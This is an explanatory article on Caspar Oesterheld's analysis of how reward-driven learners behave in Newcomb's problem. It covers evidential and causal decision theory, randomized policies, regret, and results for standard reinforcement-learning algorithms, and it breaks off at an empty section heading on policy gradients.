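# Oesterheld on the law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem

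## Why would an agent that repeats what has paid take one box?

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory and artificial intelligence, published the short blog post *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* on 15 February 2018. In it, he considers how an agent that repeats whatever has worked well behaves in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a choice that someone has already predicted, and what changes if the agent chooses at random. Five weeks earlier, in the note *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (2018), he had shown that such an agent ends up following evidential decision theory, one of the two main rival theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking one box.

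### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick described it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

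A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. If utility is proportional to money, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, since the box is 90% likely to be full given that the agent takes only that box. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) instead asks which option has the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot influence, including the content of the opaque box. If q is the probability that this box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better for every value of q.

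The philosopher Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, writes the two standards side by side. For an act A and possible circumstances K (here, a full box and an empty one):

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The formulas differ only in the probability they use to weight each circumstance. EDT uses the circumstance's probability given the act, while CDT uses its unconditional probability. With these prizes, the two theories recommend different choices whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the puzzle does not require a near-infallible predictor.

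Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than half a century without settling it, as Wolfgang Schwarz notes in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Oesterheld at first sets that argument aside and asks what an agent that repeats rewarded actions would come to do.

### From habit to evidential decision theory

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the classic account of such habits, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction" become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur in it. Responses followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

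In Thorndike's formulation, a response grows stronger when satisfaction accompanies it or soon follows, even if the animal has no idea why. Ignoring causation in this way is harmless in most situations, since what regularly follows an act is usually what the act caused. In Newcomb's problem, however, a million dollars regularly follows one-boxing even though one-boxing did not cause the money to be there.

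Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, works similarly. The program's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each available action. In each round, it draws one action at random according to the policy (the sampled action) and receives a reward. Many such programs also keep a Q-value for every action, an estimate of the reward that follows that action in a given situation. The simplest estimate is a running average. After an action's n-th reward, R, the program replaces the old Q-value Q with Q + (R − Q)/n. Over time, the program shifts towards actions with high Q-values. Reward corresponds roughly to satisfaction, and the Q-value to Thorndike's bond between situation and response.

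Thorndike also thought that repetition itself strengthens the bond between a situation and a response, so a mildly satisfying response made often may win out over a more satisfying one made rarely. An animal that learned this way and started out two-boxing might go on collecting its $1,000 indefinitely. The argument below instead concerns an agent that compares the average payoffs of its actions, which removes this effect of frequency. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how far standard algorithms resemble such an agent.

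Oesterheld starts from the worry that decision theories may seem untestable because they involve counterfactuals, and nobody observes what an agent would have earned by choosing otherwise. A learner facing a Newcomb-like problem can still choose whatever action was followed by high rewards in past problems of a similar structure. Oesterheld shows that this procedure leads to EDT, a result he calls "trivial to prove".

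If past rounds are alike, the average reward over those in which the agent took action A approaches the expected reward conditional on A as their number grows. EDT ranks options by this same conditional expectation, V(A). So an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward picks, up to sampling error, the action that EDT favours, and it can do this without any notion of evidence or news.

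In an invented run of 200 rounds, the agent takes one box in 100 rounds and both boxes in the other 100, and the predictor is right in 90 of each 100.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 90 rounds at $1,000,000 | 10 rounds at $0 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | 10 rounds at $1,001,000 | 90 rounds at $1,000 | $101,000 |

The averages are again the two EDT values. Real runs would scatter around them, but with 100 rounds of each choice, the typical chance error in either average is about $30,000, far less than the $799,000 gap between them. If the predictor were right only 51% of the time, the gap would shrink to $19,000 and the agent would need thousands of rounds to detect it reliably.

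Oesterheld gives two reasons for publishing a result so easy to prove. First, people often find it surprising or counter-intuitive that EDT amounts to doing what has worked well in the past. Second, the result is relevant to how simple decision-making policies in artificial intelligence behave in such problems, and to how to build a chosen decision theory into a standard framework.

The correspondence with EDT holds even when both boxes are transparent. Preston Greene observes in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) that followers of EDT then take both boxes, just as followers of CDT do, and that both tend to end up poor. A learner that can see the money also comes to take both boxes, because "box full" and "box empty" are now two different situations in Thorndike's sense, with separate averages, and in each of them two-boxing has paid $1,000 more.

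### When the argument works

The conclusion depends on several features of the set-up, and the easiest to overlook is that the agent must eventually find out what it earned. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, contrasts a version of the problem in which the agent's scorer sees the money with one in which somebody covertly invests it towards the agent's goals and the scorer never sees it. In the second version, there are no observed payoffs to average, so the score has to come from an estimate of what the choice was worth, and that estimate may itself be evidential or causal. For animals, the delay before the reward also matters. Thorndike expected that a cat whose door opened one second after it turned a button would soon learn to turn it, while a cat that had to wait 500 seconds would almost certainly never form the habit. A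 program with a good memory can learn from a payoff that arrives later than that, but there is still a limit to how long it can wait.

The agent must also try each option more than once. If it tries each once and then always repeats whichever has the higher average payoff, there is a one-in-ten chance that the box is empty the only time it one-boxes, and it gets nothing. Two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, so the agent would then two-box every time and never learn that one-boxing pays more on average.

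It also matters that a choice in one round does not influence later predictions. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, one-boxing in one round causes the box to be full in the next, and a follower of CDT who cares about total earnings will give up $1,000 now for a million in the next round. One-boxing would then no longer be a sign of EDT. Wells, who also imagines agents facing the problem month after month, rules this out by stipulating that they believe each decision is a one-off and lose their memories between rounds. A learner cannot give up its memory, but it can fix its schedule of trials in advance, so that early payoffs cannot affect later choices or the predictions of them, or it can study the records of other people who faced the boxes.

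Finally, the agent must have no way of committing itself before the prediction. Schwarz points out in a blog post that it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing at that stage should do so. Even the causal theorist would approve, because the commitment would help to bring about the full box. The two theories disagree only when the chance to commit is gone.

Well before the 2018 note, the economists Max Albert and Ronald Heiner (2001) reached a similar result with an evolutionary model. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, players from two populations, predictors and "predictees", meet at random. The predictors can foresee a predictee's choice by observing the predictee's type. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utilities, and it one-boxes. The other ignores its predictability and two-boxes. Given that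 the predictors can observe types, evolution favours the one-boxers. Types that earn more become more common, much as a single learner comes to repeat the actions that have been rewarded.

Albert and Heiner's model differs from the note because its predictors respond to the player's type, so being a one-boxer causes a better payoff. A causal theorist will point to this difference. Albert and Heiner prove by an explicit causal analysis that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. The result is evidence that a disposition to one-box is profitable, but it leaves open whether one-boxing is the better act once the box is in front of you. Oesterheld lists their paper only with a "perhaps" among earlier work on which decision theory describes reinforcement learning.

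### Were the one-boxers only lucky in their boxes?

A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table above and still take both boxes, because she compares the payoffs within each column. In the 100 rounds with a full box, taking both boxes paid $1,001,000 and taking one paid $1,000,000. In the 100 rounds with an empty box, the amounts were $1,000 and nothing. One-boxing therefore paid $1,000 less than two-boxing would have in every round. The one-boxing rounds have the higher average only because 90 of them had a full box, compared with 10 of the two-boxing rounds, and the choice made in a round did not affect what its box contained.

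Greene makes the same point in terms of experiments. One-boxing does better if we compare the average return on each act without controlling for the prediction, but that comparison establishes only a correlation. With the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes always yields exactly $1,000 more. The learner's record is an uncontrolled experiment, so it doesn't show that one-boxing causes the higher return.

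Wells uses a case called "Bluecomb" to show that wealth can be misleading. An observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue grows rich despite leaving $1,000 behind each time, while Green could not have done better. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, then the best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is that people with E are frequently offered a million dollars. Schwarz compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, but nobody concludes that flying business class would make them rich.

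The learner does not go wrong in Bluecomb, however. Its eyes stay the same colour from round to round, so it finds the box full equally often after either choice and learns to take both. EDT gives the same answer, as Wells acknowledges, for an agent who knows her own eye colour. Newcomb's problem differs because E varies with the choice and the agent cannot see it. A learner that could see its own scan results would sort its rounds by them and learn to two-box.

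The causal theorist's opponent also cannot simply reply that one-boxing has the higher expected return. Wells notes that an option's expected return is the same thing as its evidential expected value, so saying that rational agents maximize it assumes EDT. The same goes for the learner's averages. Oesterheld remarks that even a committed two-boxer, after asking for both boxes, should expect to find only about $1,000. Both camps can therefore agree that the averages are good forecasts, but they disagree about whether such forecasts should guide the choice.

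Evidentialists still have an answer. The agent's only aim was money, and the two-boxer can foresee in every round that her way of choosing will leave her with less of it. They ask why, if she is so smart, she isn't rich. She replies that she never had a chance at the million. Her reply assumes that she would have left with nothing had she taken one box, but she didn't take one box, so the record can't confirm this. The learner doesn't need such claims. I think this is a fair point about evidence but a weaker one about rationality, since the causal theorist infers her counterfactual from the rules of the game, which nobody disputes.

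In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), Arif Ahmed attacks the appeal to missing opportunities more directly, using a device from the debate on free will. Jones can press button M, which by itself does nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M but does not guarantee one. If the chip detects the pattern, a man named Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an additional $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed concludes that the million was nevertheless open to him, because he was able to press M, which nobody would have stopped him from doing, and was not able to press it without getting the million, which Black would already have added.

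Ahmed claims only that the argument succeeds if an onlooker who is ready to intervene, but never has to, deprives a person of an opportunity, as many philosophers think one does in the original cases. Someone who denies this can keep the causal theorist's defence. Ahmed also discusses and rejects the objection that Jones could not have pressed M at that moment because his brain had not shown the necessary pattern.

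Wells tries to describe a fair test in which the evidentialist does worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor who has forecast that choice then operates a light. The predictor turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects the agent to take it for free, turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects a purchase, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the predictor is 99% reliable, a follower of EDT will prefer to buy whether the light is on or off. When it is on, buying has an expected gain of $2,900, against $2,700 for taking the box for free. When it is off, buying has an expected loss of $3,700, against $3,900. Foreseeing that she would buy if she saw the light, the follower of EDT pays a $2,000 fee to choose without looking, takes the box for free, and loses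 an average of $1,000 a round. The follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000.

An agent that repeats what has paid would do even worse. If it kept separate averages for "light on" and "light off", it would learn to buy the box in both situations and lose $2,000 a round. So repeating what has paid in each situation doesn't guarantee doing well overall. Ahmed disputes Wells's conclusion about EDT. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, he argues that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer despite having the same opportunities. He says the example can be made precise in four ways, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each of them.

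## What changes when the agent chooses at random?

In most of the examples so far, the predictor forecasts the action itself. But a learner that has to try both options will often choose between them at random. Even a predictor who has studied its program may then know only how likely each action is. When Oesterheld shared his post about such agents on the forum LessWrong, its only commenter, cousin_it, praised it for filling in a small detail of something people thought they already understood.

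### Two comparisons with opposite results

Suppose the agent picks a probability p of one-boxing and lets a random draw decide the action. The predictor knows p but not the result of the draw, and she fills the opaque box with probability p. She could do this by running a copy of the agent's program with fresh random numbers and putting the million in the box if the copy one-boxes.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* uses a version of this kind, although in most statements of the problem the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. The paper defends the change as more realistic for artificial intelligence, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and somebody who knows its source code can predict the probabilities behind its choices.

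With the usual prizes and p = 0.8, an agent that plays 1,000 rounds takes one box in about 800 of them and both boxes in about 200. The box is full in 80% of each group, because the predictor does not know how the draw will come out. The one-boxing rounds therefore average $800,000 and the two-boxing rounds $801,000. All the rounds together average $800,200. Other values of p give the same pattern:

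| p | Average when taking one box | Average when taking both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.8 | $800,000 | $801,000 | $800,200 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

Within each row, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. An agent that reinforces the sampled action makes this comparison, so it lowers p a little. Two-boxing is still $1,000 ahead at the new p, so the agent lowers p again. Each reduction of 0.01 costs the agent $9,990 a round, but the comparison between the two actions doesn't include that loss. If the process continues, the agent ends up taking both boxes every time and earning $1,000 a round.

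An agent that reinforces its choice of p compares the figures in the last column. Its average income is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or $1,000 + $999,000p, which rises with p. The agent therefore moves towards p = 1, where it earns $1,000,000 a round.

The two signals differ greatly in strength. At p = 0.8, a single round's payoff typically differs from the average by about $400,000, so a learner would need more than a million rounds of each action to detect a $1,000 difference reliably. It could tell p = 0.8 from p = 0.9 after about a hundred rounds of each. With other prizes, the drift towards two-boxing can be much faster. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box always holds 5. Two-boxing pays 5 more at every p, which a learner could notice within a few rounds. Average income still rises with p,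 from 5 to 10. The paper also proves that, under fairly general conditions, if a learner keeps trying both actions and settles on a policy, that policy must be two-boxing.

### Which choice should the reward strengthen?

An agent that randomizes chooses only the probability p, and chance determines the action. If it happens to two-box and finds the box full, it cannot choose to have that luck again. In the next round it can only keep p or change it, so it makes sense to compare how much money has followed each setting of p and repeat the one that has done best.

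An agent can ignore the draw and take both boxes, but if it does so regularly, it is less likely to take one box than its official p suggests. The predictor responds to the real probability, so she will leave the box empty more often. This answers the objection that the agent should take both boxes whatever the result of the draw, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more at every value of p.

In ordinary problems, it makes no difference which of the two the agent reinforces. Let r₁ be the average reward for one-boxing and r₂ the average reward for two-boxing. Average income is

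J(p) = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂.

If r₁ and r₂ do not depend on p, income rises with p exactly when r₁ is larger than r₂. Strengthening the more rewarding action then also improves the policy. If they do depend on p, the effect of a small change in p has two parts:

J′(p) = (r₁ − r₂) + [p × r₁′ + (1 − p) × r₂′].

The first part is the difference in expected payoff between the two actions at the current p, which is −$1,000 here. The second part comes from the predictor's response to the new p and is +$1,000,000. They add up to the $999,000 in the income formula. An agent that reinforces sampled actions responds only to the first part.

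*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* describes a similar difficulty for self-driving cars. If a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen, the careful days will probably look better, because fewer accidents make up for the longer journeys. But if many such cars then always drive carefully, and people know it, other drivers may start to cut them off, which makes journeys even longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The daily experiment missed this because it measured only the effect of driving carefully on a given day, when other drivers didn't know the car would do so.

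Some philosophers distinguish a decision from the act it selects, and the paper adopts this distinction by treating the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. This helps to reconcile the drift towards two-boxing with Oesterheld's earlier result that repeating what has worked leads to EDT, because each learner follows EDT for the options it compares. If the options are values of p, choosing a high p is good news about the box, so EDT recommends p = 1. If the agent already knows p and the options are the two actions, the result of the draw is no news about the box, so EDT recommends taking both, as it does for someone who has seen her own brain scan.

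### Is the drift a form of causal reasoning?

A change in the timing shows that a learner that ends up two-boxing is not following CDT, though it may look that way. Suppose the agent first sets p on a dial. A machine reads the dial and fills the box with probability p, and only afterwards a random draw decides which boxes the agent takes. Raising p now causes the million to be more likely, so CDT recommends p = 1.

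The learner that reinforces sampled actions behaves as before. Whatever the probability p of one-boxing, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the learner lowers p and ends up with $1,000 a round. It learns only from its rewards, which are the same whether the predictor foresees p or the machine reads it.

| | Predictor has foreseen p | Machine fills the box because of p |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, choosing p | p = 0 | p = 1 |
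| EDT, choosing p | p = 1 | p = 1 |
| Reinforcing the sampled action | drifts to p = 0 | drifts to p = 0 |
| Reinforcing p | moves to p = 1 | moves to p = 1 |

Neither kind of reinforcement matches CDT in both columns. No learner that relies on rewards alone could, because it would have to behave differently in two situations that give it identical records. To follow CDT, an agent also needs some knowledge of what causes what.

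The learner's mistake is to treat p as fixed when it compares the actions, and then to change p as a result of the comparison. A causal theorist could say that the learner is following CDT at a later moment, after the machine has filled the box, when CDT does recommend taking both boxes. But an agent that could reconsider at that point would not be bound by the draw, so the number on the dial would no longer be its probability of one-boxing.

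### What happens when the record mixes different policies?

The drift towards two-boxing also depends on comparing rounds with similar values of p. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 and another 1,000 at p = 0.1, and then puts all the results together:

| | One-boxing rounds | of which full | Two-boxing rounds | of which full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 100 | 90 |
| p = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
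| Together | 1,000 | 820 | 1,000 | 180 |

One-boxing now averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000, even though two-boxing is $1,000 ahead at each value of p. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because most of the one-boxing rounds come from the period when p was high and the box was usually full. In the pooled record, an action is evidence about the policy that produced it, and so about whether the box was full. An agent that used this record to reinforce sampled actions would raise p.

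With the usual prizes, one-boxing can come out ahead even if the policies are much closer together. If half the rounds use p = 0.79 and half p = 0.81, two-boxing is still ahead in the pooled record, by $375 on average. With 0.78 and 0.82, one-boxing is ahead by $1,500. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, even a slight connection between the action and p can outweigh the certain bonus. With prizes of 10 and 5, two policies equally far from 0.5 would have to be about as far apart as 0.15 and 0.85 before one-boxing came out ahead.

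Reinforcement can therefore push a learner toward either action for a while, depending on how it weights old experience. If the learner starts at p = 0.8 and later falls to p = 0.2, its early rounds contain most of the one-boxing and most of the money. After 1,000 rounds at each value, a plain average over its whole history gives $680,000 for one-boxing and $321,000 for two-boxing, which favours raising p again. A learner that gives recent rounds more weight will mostly compare actions taken at similar values of p, so the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing will be clearer.

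### Minimizing regret can mean earning the least

Researchers often judge learning algorithms by their regret, the difference between the reward the best available option would have given and the reward the agent received. A common standard requires the average regret per round to approach zero. This works well when an option's value does not depend on how likely the agent is to choose it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) show in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the standard can fail badly in Newcomb's problem.

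In their variant, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is again its probability. Two-boxing is worth p/4 more. The agent takes both boxes with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4.

It misses the extra p/4 whenever it takes one box, which happens with probability p, so its expected regret is

p × p/4 = p²/4.

The agent's payoff and regret both rise with p. At p = 0, it earns 1/4 and has no regret. At p = 1, it earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. To minimize regret, it must therefore choose the policy that earns the least. Minimizing the ratio of the best available payoff to the agent's own has the same flaw, because that ratio rises from 1 at p = 0 to 4/3 at p = 1.

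With the usual prizes, regret is $1,000 × p. A consistent two-boxer earns $1,000 a round and has zero regret, while a consistent one-boxer earns $1 million a round and has a regret of $1,000, the amount left behind. Regret compares payoffs within a row of the first table, so minimising it favours the same policy as reinforcing the sampled action.

Oesterheld and colleagues think it undesirable to require an agent to minimize its reward in this version of the problem. A causal theorist may accept low earnings when the contents of the boxes are already fixed, but she has less reason to do so if the choice of p causes the payoffs.

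They also give a case that does not involve the disputed bonus. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, as before, and two-boxing is worth the same. Neither option is ever better than the other, so regret is zero whatever the agent does. But an agent that always one-boxes earns 3/4, three times as much as one that always two-boxes, and a standard based only on regret cannot distinguish between them.

Randomization is more helpful in another of their examples, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent can take a guaranteed payment of 1/2 or a second option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the guaranteed payment and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't randomize always has a regret of 1/2. If it takes the guaranteed payment, the second option would have paid 1, and if it takes the second option, it gets 0 instead of 1/2.

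Suppose instead that the second option can depend only on the probability p of taking the certain payment, and pays 1 with that probability. At p = 1/2, both options are worth 1/2 and regret disappears. This still does not give the highest income. At p = 3/4, the agent would earn 9/16 on average, because the second option would be worth 3/4 whenever the agent took it.

Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rationality to require randomization, although they think artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. To predict such an agent's random choices, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream. They argue that a theory of choice should nonetheless assume as little as possible about the problem, and that it would be odd for it to depend on independent randomness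 almost always being available.

### Comparing policies fairly

Reinforcing policies avoids the drift towards two-boxing, but it has its own difficulty. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a law of effect for whole policies, under which an agent follows a policy more often if high rewards have accompanied it. They move from actions to policies for a different reason, which is that situations in their setting rarely repeat exactly. A policy in their sense maps observations to actions, so the agent can apply it in new situations.

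They imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses from a set of numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the chosen number as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number. The other takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. The first policy never does worse than the second on the same set. But if the agent tries the first on sets like {0.2, 0.4} and the second on sets like {0.6, 0.9}, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the agent adopts the worse policy.

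The same could happen with p. Suppose the opaque box could hold at most $500,000 in some rounds and $1,000,000 in the others. If the agent tried p = 0.9 only in the $500,000 rounds and p = 0.8 only in the $1,000,000 rounds, it would average $450,100 with the first setting and $800,200 with the second. The agent would then lower p because it had tested the two settings in different rounds.

A fixed schedule of tests does not solve the problem in general. Alternating between two policies works if odd and even rounds are alike, but the rewards may depend on whether a round is odd or even. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that every deterministic schedule favours the wrong policy on some sequence of problems.

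Their own solution is to judge each hypothesis by whether it delivers the reward it promises. In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward for taking it. An agent must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the agent itself expects, and it may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises. If a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises that number as the reward, the reward always matches the promise, even if the agent tests the hypothesis only on poor sets, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. By a similar argument, such agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem if one-boxing reliably brings the million.

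The more obvious solution is to assign policies to rounds at random, as in a medical trial. Over many rounds, each policy is then tried on the same mixture of problems. When there is a predictor, however, the result depends on what she knows. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before each round to choose between p = 0.8 and p = 0.9. If the predictor learns how the coin landed, the agent averages $800,200 with p = 0.8 and $900,100 with p = 0.9, and it correctly prefers p = 0.9.

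If the predictor knows only that the agent will toss a coin to choose between one-boxing probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, she expects one-boxing with probability 0.85 and fills the box with that probability in every round. The rounds at 0.8 then average $850,200 and those at 0.9 average $850,100. The lower setting appears to earn $100 more, so an agent that reinforces its settings starts to drift towards two-boxing. This happens because the predictor responds to the average of the two settings, not to the one chosen in each round. To learn that one-boxing earns more, the agent would have to vary the probability she responds to, for example by using one setting for a long block of rounds and another for the next.

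## What do standard reinforcement-learning algorithms do?

Published results on learning programs in Newcomb's problem seem to conflict, since some programs learn to one-box and others gradually come to two-box. Much of the difference comes from what the predictor predicts. An ordinary learner finds the more profitable choice if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, but it can settle on the less profitable one if she responds only to the policy.

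### When the predictor foresees the action

In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) imagine an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair an oil leak while a human in a small submarine decides whether to repair another. Repairing costs the robot 2,000 if the human also repairs and 4,000 if not. Not repairing costs it 1,000 if the human repairs and 3,000 if not. The robot therefore saves 1,000 by not repairing, whatever the human does, so repairing corresponds to one-boxing.

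In the Newcomb version, the human's choice matches the robot's with a fixed probability a. The expected cost of repairing is 4,000 − 2,000a, and the expected cost of not repairing is 1,000 + 2,000a. Repairing has the lower expected cost if a is above 0.75.

Meyer and colleagues ran SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates Q-values from the actions the agent takes, for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results of 50 runs. The agent usually took the action with the higher Q-value but chose at random 10% of the time. It learned to repair when a was high and not to repair when a was low. When a was near 0.75, where the costs are almost equal, it chose more or less at random. A learner that used plain averages came even closer to the choice with the higher expected utility.

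The prediction matches the robot's action just as reliably when the robot picks at random, as if the predictor could foresee the draw. Each action therefore has a fixed average payoff, and finding the better one is an ordinary learning task. The experiment supports the earlier argument that learning from average payoffs leads to one-boxing, but it does not cover the case where the predictor knows only p, the probability of one-boxing.

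### Why a learner that settles must two-box

To cover that case, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* defines a Newcomblike decision process. Rewards and later situations depend on the current situation and the action, as in the usual model of a learning task, but they can also depend directly on the policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the expected reward is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing.

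The paper studies learners that choose actions using estimated Q-values. Its main theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes almost only actions with the highest or nearly highest Q-values, and that if its policy converges, its Q-values become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable, meaning it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy.

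Suppose the learner settled at p = 0.6. Its Q-values would approach 6 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing. It would then two-box more and more often, so p could not stay at 0.6. For the same reason, the learner cannot settle at any other p above 0, including p = 1, where the accurate Q-values are 10 and 15. At p = 0 they are 0 and 5, so the learner keeps two-boxing and earns 5 a round, instead of the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing.

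Philosophers disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable. Some problems also have several ratifiable policies. In a coordination game from the paper, the agent meets an opponent who follows the same policy, and they each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, although the last earns only 2/3 on average.

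An agent can keep one-boxing if it stops exploring. Suppose it tries two-boxing a few times while p is low and gets 5 each time. It then one-boxes regularly, gets 10, and never tries two-boxing again. Its Q-value for two-boxing remains 5, although two-boxing would now give 15. Because this estimate is out of date, the agent keeps one-boxing and earns more than it would by regularly two-boxing. The paper proves that without continued exploration, a settled policy need only satisfy a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it actually takes have the same expected reward. A policy that always takes one action meets this condition automatically.

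### Learners that find the best policy, and learners that never settle

In other problems, the ratifiable policy is also the best one. The paper's example is a variant of Death in Damascus, a puzzle that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in the 1970s. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death chooses between the two cities with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 10 for escaping Death, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo, and 0 for meeting him in Damascus.

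If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, Damascus is worth 10a and Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a. The two are equal only at a = 2/3, so that is the only ratifiable policy. The agent's average reward, 20a − 15a², is also highest there, at about 6.7. Always going to Aleppo would earn 5, and always staying in Damascus would earn nothing.

The researchers tested softmax learners, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's Q-value and T is the temperature. The choice is nearly random when T is high, and the learner increasingly favours the action with the higher Q-value as T falls. They ran 20,000 trials for each of many cooling rates, and 510,000 for each of several rates in a narrow range where the results changed abruptly. They counted a run as successful if the Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, since it would be about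 5 if the agent always went there. The learners reliably found the 2/3 mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. It cannot settle on this mixture because, as ε shrinks, it chooses one city with probability close to 1, and neither city is best for an agent that always goes there.

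Even a softmax learner may never settle on a policy. In the paper's Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three actions with probability 1/3. But near this policy, an action gives a higher reward if the agent is slightly more likely to take it, so the learner moves away from equal mixing. Elsewhere, each action gives a higher reward when the agent is more likely to take the next one in a cycle, so no single action stays best. The paper proves that if a softmax learner keeps exploring while its temperature falls towards zero, then with probability 1 its policy never converges.

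### An unsettled learner can one-box almost all the time

A learner that does not settle on two-boxing may still take one box in nearly every round. In an invented example, an ε-greedy agent uses plain averages in the version with prizes of 10 and 5. It has averaged 10 from one-boxing and has tried two-boxing once, for 5. For simplicity, the box is full whenever one-boxing is the agent's usual choice and empty whenever two-boxing is. The agent changes its usual choice only if the other action has a strictly higher average.

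| Usual choice | What happens next | New average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box | A random trial of two-boxing pays 15 | 10 |
| One box | Another trial pays 15 | 11.67 |
| Both boxes | The box is now empty, so two-boxing pays 5 | 10 |
| Both boxes | Two-boxing pays 5 again | 9 |

The agent then returns to one-boxing, and two more lucky trials start the cycle again. If it makes a random trial in 1% of rounds, two trials take about 200 rounds, but the agent switches back after only two rounds of regular two-boxing. It therefore one-boxes in about 198 of every 202 rounds and earns close to 10 a round. If the trials become rarer over time, the share of one-boxing approaches 100%, but the agent keeps switching, so its policy never converges.

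The paper's theorems on action frequencies, which cover agents whose exploration shrinks towards zero and whose share of rounds for each action approaches a limit, allow this outcome. If two actions both keep a positive share, always taking one must give the same reward as always taking the other. Always one-boxing gives 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so one of these actions must eventually take up almost every round. Another theorem gives conditions under which an action's share can fall to zero even though the agent keeps trying it. Two-boxing meets one of these conditions because its reward is below 10 once it becomes the usual choice.

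The theorems also allow the opposite outcome. If the agent starts out two-boxing, it earns 5, and when it randomly tries one-boxing, it usually finds the box empty. One-boxing then looks worse than two-boxing, so the agent has no reason to change.

### Why policy gradients point the wrong way

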